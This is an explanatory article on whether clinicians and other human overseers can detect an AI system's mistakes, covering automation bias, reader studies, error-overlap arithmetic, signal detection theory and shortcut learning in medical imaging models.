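# Can people still catch an AI's mistakes when it does not reason as they do? Evidence from medicine and its meaning for AI oversight

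## What a human overseer is asked to do when an AI does the task

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches what an AI system produces and steps in when the output is wrong. Many plans for using AI safely depend on it, and some laws require it, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Oversight only helps if the person notices the mistakes. Medicine offers more direct evidence on this than most fields, because clinicians already work with algorithms and the right answer often becomes known later.

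A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, the X-ray examination that looks for breast cancer in women without symptoms. An AI system has already analysed the four images, two of each breast. It has outlined one spot on the left breast and given it a suspicion score of 35 out of 100. It has not marked a faint cluster of white specks on the right breast. The radiologist has to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. This case is invented, but the display is realistic. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham with a commercial tool that marks every region scoring 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100.

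Suppose the outlined spot is harmless and the specks are an early cancer. Calling the woman back because of the outlined spot would be a commission error, which means acting on a wrong suggestion from the system. Passing over the specks because they are unmarked would be an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors seem harder to avoid because the system does not direct attention to the tissue that would reveal its mistake, as it does when it marks a harmless spot.

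Psychologists trace both errors to automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system against other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist with this bias relies on the marks instead of searching the image. Dismissing every mark would not solve the problem, because it would prevent all commission errors but also discard every correct warning.

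The radiologist in this case is an overseer, a person whose job is to review an AI system's output and correct or reject it when it is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide that job into monitoring and intervening. They note that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. They also rank three things an organisation may expect of its overseers. The least demanding is handover, where the person takes over once the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding because the person must spot a bad output while the system appears to be working normally. The most demanding is synergy, where the person overrides the system when it is wrong and relies on it when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone. Overseeing the mammogram reading requires at least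 error detection, and hospitals that buy such software usually hope for synergy.

### An old worry about automation

Doubts about this job are much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer ran normal operations and a human operator stood by for trouble. The central irony is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If engineers can write the rules down completely, the computer will apply them to more variables, and faster, than any person can follow. The operator therefore cannot verify the steps and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should decide what is acceptable.

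Bainbridge added that skills fade when people do not use them. An expert who has spent months watching a machine may perform close to the level of a beginner in an emergency, which calls for more skill than ordinary running does. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned while running it by hand, but their successors never had that practice. Bainbridge also cited research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

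Bainbridge concluded that if an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even when another method would work better. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace where the disagreement began.

Not all of this applies to a radiologist, who can look at a still image for as long as necessary and is not waiting for a needle to move. But later experiments also gave reason for concern about attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on two problems that had mostly been studied separately. One was complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because other tasks compete for their attention. The other was automation bias. Both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not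 remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The experiments used the alarms and decision aids of their day, but given these findings, anyone who expects a warning to "stay critical" to be enough needs to provide evidence that it is.

### Three abilities that "competence" runs together

A competent clinician is not necessarily a competent overseer, because competence here covers at least three abilities. The first is doing the task well without seeing any AI output. The second is judging a particular AI output. The third is knowing when to distrust the system as a whole, or for a certain kind of case. A person can lose one of these abilities while keeping another.

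In the Nottingham experiment, for example, readers who found most of a set of cancers on their own found well under half of the same cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. They presumably still had the skill but used it differently with the AI's output in front of them. The reverse can apparently happen too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes endoscopists whose detection rate without AI fell after they began using it routinely, although in trials the same sort of aid raises detection while it is switched on.

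Some kinds of output are also harder to check than others. A radiologist can check an outlined spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis that a language model has argued for in fluent prose may take nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference in the time and skill needed for checking may be one reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and no trial in the review tested it.

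Someone can have the other two abilities in full and still be unable to tell when to distrust a system. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could have been excellent at recognising sepsis and quick to dismiss false alerts without learning either number. The false alerts would not have revealed the problem, since even a good alarm for an uncommon condition produces many of them, and the missed episodes produced no alert at all. Sánchez observes that clinicians meet alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from those cases how a model performs across a population. Gaube and colleagues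 distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from "systemic" oversight, where people watch aggregate results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained.

### What it means for a system to work in non-human ways

An AI system can use different cues from those a person would use. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose audit Sánchez summarises, examined a commercial program that selected patients for additional care. The program used past spending on a patient's health care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed the help. A doctor judging who was sickest would be unlikely to start with spending, and could not tell from the program's scores that the program had done so.

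A system can also take steps that a person would not take. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent AI models 544 short questions that most people can answer. They counted 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple text procedure, 111 of them involving small, fast models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer, so an overseer who read only the working would have missed the error. People also make copying mistakes, but few would contradict their own complete and correct solution in nearly a third of the cases where they went wrong.

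Finally, a system can fail on cases that people find easy. One question in the same test showed a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. These results exaggerate how often such failures happen, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Even on those questions, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The pattern is well known, and in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call AI capabilities "jagged" because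 of it. An overseer who checks most carefully where a human colleague would be likely to make a mistake could miss errors on tasks that people find easy.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine

Researchers can measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes only if they know which outputs were mistakes. In many kinds of work nobody finds out, but in breast screening a biopsy confirms a cancer, and two or three years of clear follow-up make it reasonable to treat the earlier mammogram as normal.

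Medicine also has settled measures of how well a reader does. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found before the next screening round. Sensitivity was therefore 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two people. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between these two measures. Someone who called every mammogram healthy would be right about more than 99 women in 100, with perfect specificity but a sensitivity of zero.

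Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms was in routine use well before current AI. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* puts its use at more than 70% of screening examinations in the United States, and describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no improvement in the radiologists' performance. Early results had been promising, and the later finding is a good reason to study the clinician and the software together in ordinary use.

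### How a reader study works, and what it can show

Most of the evidence about catching AI errors comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true answers are known. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance to manufacturers from the FDA, the American regulator, describes the usual design. Several clinicians read the same cases twice, once with the software and once without it. The sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that clinicians do not rely on memory, and researchers should randomise the order of cases and conditions. Because the clinicians and cases stay the same, researchers can attribute a change in sensitivity or specificity to the software with some confidence. In a sequential version, used for software meant as a second opinion, the clinician completes an ordinary reading before seeing the software's marks.

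Cancers are rare in screening, and AI errors on cancers are rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At four per 1,000, an AI that missed one cancer in five would miss 14 in 17,500 mammograms, and no volunteer will read that many twice. Researchers therefore use enriched test sets, which contain far more disease or far more AI errors than occur in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases. Chen's team went further and chose 60 cases on which the AI was wrong 28 times. The FDA advises manufacturers against selecting cases by how the software performed on them. That is sensible when the aim is to show that a product works, but a study of whether people catch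 its errors can hardly avoid selecting cases this way.

A study of this kind can show that readers are susceptible to an AI's errors. If the same reader finds a cancer when working alone but misses it when the AI leaves it unmarked, and this happens across many readers and cases, then the AI's output is changing what people see or report. The study does not establish how often patients come to harm, because that depends partly on how often the AI errs in ordinary use, and the researchers set the error rate themselves.

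It also depends on whether people behave in the laboratory as they do at work, and there is direct evidence that they do not. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session. The 14 missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, and the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues concede that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the result fits a good deal of other research in which people searching for rare things give up sooner and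 report less.

It is unclear whether laboratory studies understate or overstate automation bias. Readers who see a wrong mark in every second case may grow wary of the AI and follow it less than they would in practice. They may also rely on it more than they would at work, because no patient is at stake. One way to find out would be to plant known AI errors in routine work, much as Evans and colleagues planted known cancers. They suggested that hospitals could use their method as a regular audit of readers, though setting it up even once required invented names, matching records and a block on any official report.

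## How to calculate what a human check adds

An overseer who reviews an AI's output will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its correct answers. Three rates determine whether the review reduces errors overall. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those mistakes that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, *w*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones.

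### The errors that remain after review

The overseer lets through a share 1 − *c* of the AI's mistakes, which leaves an error rate of *e*(1 − *c*). The overseer also spoils a share *w* of the correct outputs, which make up 1 − *e* of the total. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without review the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if this sum is smaller than *e*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

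*w* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

If an AI is wrong 7.5% of the time and an overseer catches 80% of its mistakes, then in 1,000 cases the AI makes 75 mistakes and the overseer corrects 60. The review reduces the total number of errors only if the overseer spoils fewer than 60 of the 925 correct outputs, which is a false override rate of about 6.5%. An overseer who spoils 2% of the correct outputs would leave about 34 errors instead of 75.

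Now suppose the developer improves the AI until it is wrong only 1% of the time, while the overseer stays the same. The overseer then has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 10 mistakes and the overseer corrects eight, so the limit on false overrides drops to 8 in 990, or about 0.8%. The overseer who changes 2% of correct outputs now spoils about 20 answers while fixing eight, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.2%.

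This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. If leaving an AI mistake uncorrected is *r* times as bad as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, the limit becomes *r* times as high. With *r* = 10, the overseer of the 1% AI could wrongly change about 8% of correct outputs before the review did more harm than good. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary recall, so a review that increases total errors can still be worth having.

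The result also depends on what counts as a catch. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question also corrects it, but in open-ended diagnosis a doctor can replace the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, leaving the patient no better off.

### Cases that both get wrong

The catch rate depends partly on whether the overseer would have got the AI's difficult cases right in the first place. Error overlap is how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases, compared with what chance would give. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that a hospital measure it before adopting a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this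 paired-error audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases, which work out as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Errors are independent if a mistake by one party doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If the errors in the example were independent, both parties would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or 0.71%. Both are actually wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

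The table also gives a ceiling for the catch rate that the clinician's own judgement of the cases can provide. The AI made 75 mistakes, and the clinician working alone had the right answer in 60 of those cases. A clinician who kept every one of those right answers would catch 60 out of 75, or 80%. Had the errors been independent, the clinician would have been right in 90.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, the same rate as in other cases. The overlap in errors therefore lowers the ceiling by about ten percentage points, even before the clinician sees the AI's output. An overseer could exceed the ceiling by recognising a bad answer, and finding the right one, in cases they would have got wrong alone.

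The clinician also has to accept the AI's answer in the 80 cases where the AI was right and the clinician was wrong. A clinician who always insisted on their own answer would get all 80 wrong, a false override rate of 8.6%, which is above the 6.5% limit. The final error rate would be the clinician's own 9.5%, worse than using the AI without review. If the clinician always knew when to insist and when to give way, only the 15 shared errors would remain, an error rate of 1.5%.

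Suppose that seeing the AI's answer halves the catch rate, from 80% to 40%. A drop this large is plausible, given how many cancers readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment missed when the AI left them unmarked. The clinician now corrects 30 of the 75 mistakes and leaves 45. Even with no false overrides, the error rate would be 4.5%, three times what it would be with perfect use of the clinician's judgement. The limit on false overrides also halves, to about 3.2%. To break even, the clinician must now defer to the AI in at least 50 of the 80 cases where it was right and they were wrong, up from 20.

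For the same reason, accuracy alone is a poor guide to which AI a hospital should buy. As Amoei and colleagues point out, two models can both be 90% accurate while one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches what they miss. A software update can also change the overlap. If a new version of the model in the example fixed 40 of the 60 mistakes that it alone made, and none of the 15 shared ones, its error rate would fall from 7.5% to 3.5%. The clinician's ceiling would also fall, from 80% to 57%, because the clinician could have avoided only 20 of the remaining 35 mistakes. The hospital should still want the update but expect less from the human check afterwards.

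Measuring overlap takes a lot of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. If the confidence interval around the measured overlap spans that limit, the audit was too small to settle the matter, and the hospital must score more cases or restrict the model's use. The model passes only if the whole interval lies below the limit. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. With 1,000 cases, only about seven shared errors are expected, which is too few for a precise estimate, and the model would pass only if there were two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind on a hospital's own cases, so the example illustrates the arithmetic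 and is not evidence of how large the overlap usually is.

### Why nobody should assume independence

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method became uncommon outside safety-critical work, mostly because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. N-version programming works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

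Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on another million cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

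The 27 versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. Eight versions failed at once on two cases.

As far as anyone could tell, the students had not copied from each other, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.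 Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that the method may deliver less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a general reason to expect this result. It defines θ as the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs from programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ². If the failures were independent, it would be the square of the average θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

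In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, or 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails together more often than they would if independent because they share the same condition. The gap is small here because the two conditions are so similar. Eckhardt and Lee also consider a more realistic spread of difficulty, in which most inputs cause no trouble and a few defeat many programs. They calculate that a majority vote among five versions would then make failures about 100 times rarer, while the independence formula gives a figure of more than 100,000 times.

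But a clinician and an AI may not find the same cases hard. If neither sees the other's answer, the rate at which both are wrong equals the product of their error rates plus the covariance, across cases, between the clinician's chance of error and the AI's. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So an AI that fails in non-human ways could in principle be easier for a person to correct than a human colleague would be.

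*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on this, comparing 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both diagnoses being compared were wrong. Combining a physician's answer with a model's gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models outperformed the average physician. This is good evidence that a human checker differs more from a model than a second model does.

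But physicians and models still tended to miss the same cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, depending on the model. If their errors were independent, the second figure would also have been about 51%. Two parties can be wrong on the same case for different reasons and give different wrong answers. This helps when a computer counts votes, because the wrong answers split the vote while votes for the right one add up. It helps a single overseer less, because the overseer may notice the disagreement but, in well over half of the cases the model misses, will not have the right diagnosis to replace the model's.

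The exact percentages will not carry over to current practice. Zöller and colleagues used GPT-4 and other models of that generation, which much stronger models have since replaced. Their cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have preferred interesting cases. Groups of five physicians also did much better than individuals, listing the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed.

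### Ability and readiness to say yes

Catch rates and false override rates tend to rise and fall together, because someone who becomes more suspicious of the AI will correct more of its mistakes but also override more of its correct answers. Signal detection theory separates this shift in suspicion from a change in the ability to tell mistakes from correct answers. It applies both to a radiologist looking for cancer and to an overseer looking for AI errors.

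The theory treats a yes/no judgement as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. Cancers look more suspicious than healthy tissue on average, but some cancers look harmless and some healthy tissue looks alarming. The radiologist calls the woman back whenever the image looks more suspicious than some level, called the criterion. Ability, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that the two kinds of image produce, measured in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

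*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

criterion = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, which in medicine is sensitivity. *F* is the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of zero means that the person cannot tell the two kinds of case apart at all. A criterion of zero means no leaning either way, and a positive one means reluctance to say yes. (Psychologists often call *d′* "sensitivity", which is not the medical meaning of the word.)

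A radiologist with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity has a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose that a year later sensitivity has fallen to 69%. If specificity has risen to 93%, *d′* is still 2 and the criterion has moved to 0.5. The radiologist still distinguishes cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, but now requires more evidence before calling a patient back. If specificity has stayed at 84%, *d′* has dropped to about 1.5 and the radiologist has lost some ability. Because the same fall in sensitivity can occur with or without a loss of ability, a study that reports only that clinicians find less disease than they used to has not shown that they have lost skill.

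A change in criterion and a loss of ability need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. The extra misses that Evans and colleagues found in the clinic also fit a change in criterion better than a loss of ability.

*d′* is unaffected by the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case. A single pair of hit and false alarm rates is not enough to test this, but researchers can check the spread by asking readers to rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Accuracy figures alone are even less informative. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance that report accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss shifts in people's thresholds caused by the system's design.

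For an overseer, the signal is an AI mistake, so the hit rate is the catch rate and the false alarm rate is the false override rate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time, but they also kept it 66% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted a wrong one. The formula then gives a *d′* of only about 0.4, because people usually kept their answer and were only slightly more likely to do so when it was right.

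Signal detection theory also helps explain why a better AI is harder to improve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for overruling the AI when all errors are equally bad. The evidence must be at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to arise from a mistake as from a correct output, where *e* is the AI's error rate. That ratio is about 12 for an AI that is wrong 7.5% of the time and 99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

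An ideal overseer with a *d′* of 2 who follows this rule exactly would catch about 40% of the 7.5% AI's mistakes and spoil 1.2% of its correct outputs. This would lower the error rate to 5.6%, removing a quarter of the errors. With the 1% AI, the same overseer should hardly ever intervene, and would catch about 10% of mistakes and lower the error rate from 1% to 0.95%. More vigilance would not improve these results, because the overseer is already using the evidence as well as possible. Only a greater ability to tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers would help. An overseer who insisted on catching 80% of mistakes would need a *d′* of about 2.4 with the 7.5% AI, and about 3.2 with the 1% AI, just to keep the error rate from rising.

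People also respond to rarity without doing any such calculation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Part of this increase is sensible if misses and false alarms do equal harm, but it is much less sensible when a miss could leave a cancer untreated. An overseer who has watched an AI be right hundreds of times in a row is in much the same position as the people searching for the rarest targets.

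## How AI mistakes differ from human mistakes, and which ones clinicians notice

An AI system that reads medical images learns from examples with known answers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those answers more closely. Using any feature that tends to accompany a disease in the training images improves the match, even if the feature has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call an unrelated feature used in this way a shortcut.

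*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and popular collections of chest X-rays contain many images taken after treatment. Because the drain is easy to see and the collapse can be hard to see, a model may learn to detect the drain instead. Such a model is of little use for diagnosis, since patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already.

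Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and that 80 of those 100 also show a drain. Nine of the other 900 show a drain placed for another reason. A model that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% on these images. If a hospital then uses it in the emergency department on untreated patients, who have no drains yet, it will miss every collapsed lung.

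A radiologist who checked the model's work before that move would have had little reason to worry. In the 80 cases the model got right, the radiologist would have seen a collapsed lung on the image and agreed. The 20 misses would have looked like the ordinary misses of an imperfect reader.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to see what such models learn. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific papers and other online sources, while more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients came from a single American research hospital, so the models could use any consistent difference between the two sets of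 images to identify infected patients. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then used software that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. It sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the image. To confirm that the letters influenced the output, they swapped them between an infected patient's X-ray and another patient's. This shifted the models' estimates more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the estimated odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources.

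Testing a model at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. A model can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a model that relies partly on sex will appear to work at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four COVID-19 image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could use as shortcuts. The researchers found such differences in the collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. But the search covered only these two kinds of shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on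 the more uniform Spanish images also did badly elsewhere.

### Cues that people cannot see

A radiologist could notice a drain or a letter in the corner of an image, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that models can also use information that experts did not know was there. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. The models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

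The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The models still worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out the anatomy. They usually did nearly as well with only a ninth of the image. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the cue the models used.

Predicting race is not itself a diagnostic mistake, but a model that diagnoses disease could use the same information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a test of whether disease models contain this information. The researchers took models trained to detect diseases, kept the image-processing part unchanged, and trained only a new final step to predict race, sex or age. The predictions were well above chance across several types of image, so the disease models had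 picked up this information without being trained to, although this does not prove that they used it to diagnose.

Later work has found some of the cues that models use to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on other known differences between the patient groups. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), models predicted race accurately from heart scans, but mostly from areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and they still did well when the researchers removed the heart from the images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. At least some of these predictions may therefore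 rely on ordinary differences that clinicians have no reason to combine, but an overseer still cannot watch for a cue until someone identifies it.

### Correct answers that do not depend on the image

Newer models that answer written questions about an image can also be right without using the evidence in it. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models on colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and other images. They erased each lesion with software that fills the gap with matching tissue, then asked whether the lesion was there. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the original images with a lesion. After the erasure, the models still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of images.

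Imperfect erasure might explain some of those reports, so specialists reviewed a sample of 36 erasures and accepted 20. On those 20 images, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. The models did respond to the images to some extent, since they never reported a lesion on a blank image and reported one on only 9% to 31% of images from patients or sites without a lesion. They probably answered partly from the lesion's surroundings.

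Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only about 10% of the lesions that had been erased. But it did no better than the original model on unedited colonoscopy frames from the same patients, some with a polyp and some without. A version that also trained on unedited images did much better on unedited frames from another hospital. The first version had apparently learned something about edited images that helped little on real ones.

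Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers withheld the images from six visual tests, three of them medical or biological, and four leading models, now about a year old, kept 60% to 99% of their usual accuracy. The medical tests were the most vulnerable. These figures include what a model would score by guessing, so they overstate the problem somewhat. *MedQA-MM* (2026) points out that a question can also give away its answer, for example when one option is unusually specific.

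### Which cancers people and AI miss

A model that uses different cues than clinicians do may still fail on the same patients. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) took 1,829 mammogram examinations that radiologists had read for earlier studies and looked for cancers on which a commercial AI and a human reader had disagreed. They found 15 cancers that the AI had missed and 11 that a person had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for the ones people missed.

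Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26 cancers without knowing whether a person or the AI had missed each one. They rated the cancers missed by people as very likely malignant in 32.5% of readings, compared with 19.5% for those missed by the AI. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people had mostly overlooked cancers that look suspicious once pointed out, while the AI had more often scored a cancer too low.

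But a mistake that people would not make themselves can still be hard for them to catch. Even though the radiologists knew that the cases were likely to be difficult, they saw no lesion in 29% of readings of the AI-missed cancers, compared with 16% of readings of the human-missed cancers. All of these numbers are uncertain because the sample was small. Ten of the 11 human-missed cancers came from one centre, and a single radiologist measured every lesion.

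In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite, that cancers which are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. They studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Experts reviewed each woman's previous mammogram, which both radiologists had passed as normal, and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible there. The better of two AI models had a sensitivity of 83.0% for those cancers and 89.5% for the others. Its sensitivity was 90.8% when two experts disagreed about a cancer's exact location and 95.5% when they agreed almost perfectly.

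Both findings can be true. The Dutch-led team compared only cancers on which a person and the AI had disagreed, so they could not measure how often both missed the same cancer. Jiang and colleagues found that the AI's miss rate rose from 10.5% to 17.0% as cases became harder for people. The errors therefore overlapped more than chance would produce, but the AI still found most of the cancers that people had missed.

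The invented hospital audit used earlier to calculate error overlap has the same pattern. In 140 of its 155 cases with an error, only the clinician or only the model was wrong. A researcher who studied just those 140 cases could find clear differences between the clinician's mistakes and the model's. The two mammography studies also agree about cancer size. In the Australian study, the better model found 88% of cancers up to 2 cm across and 95% of those 5 cm or larger.

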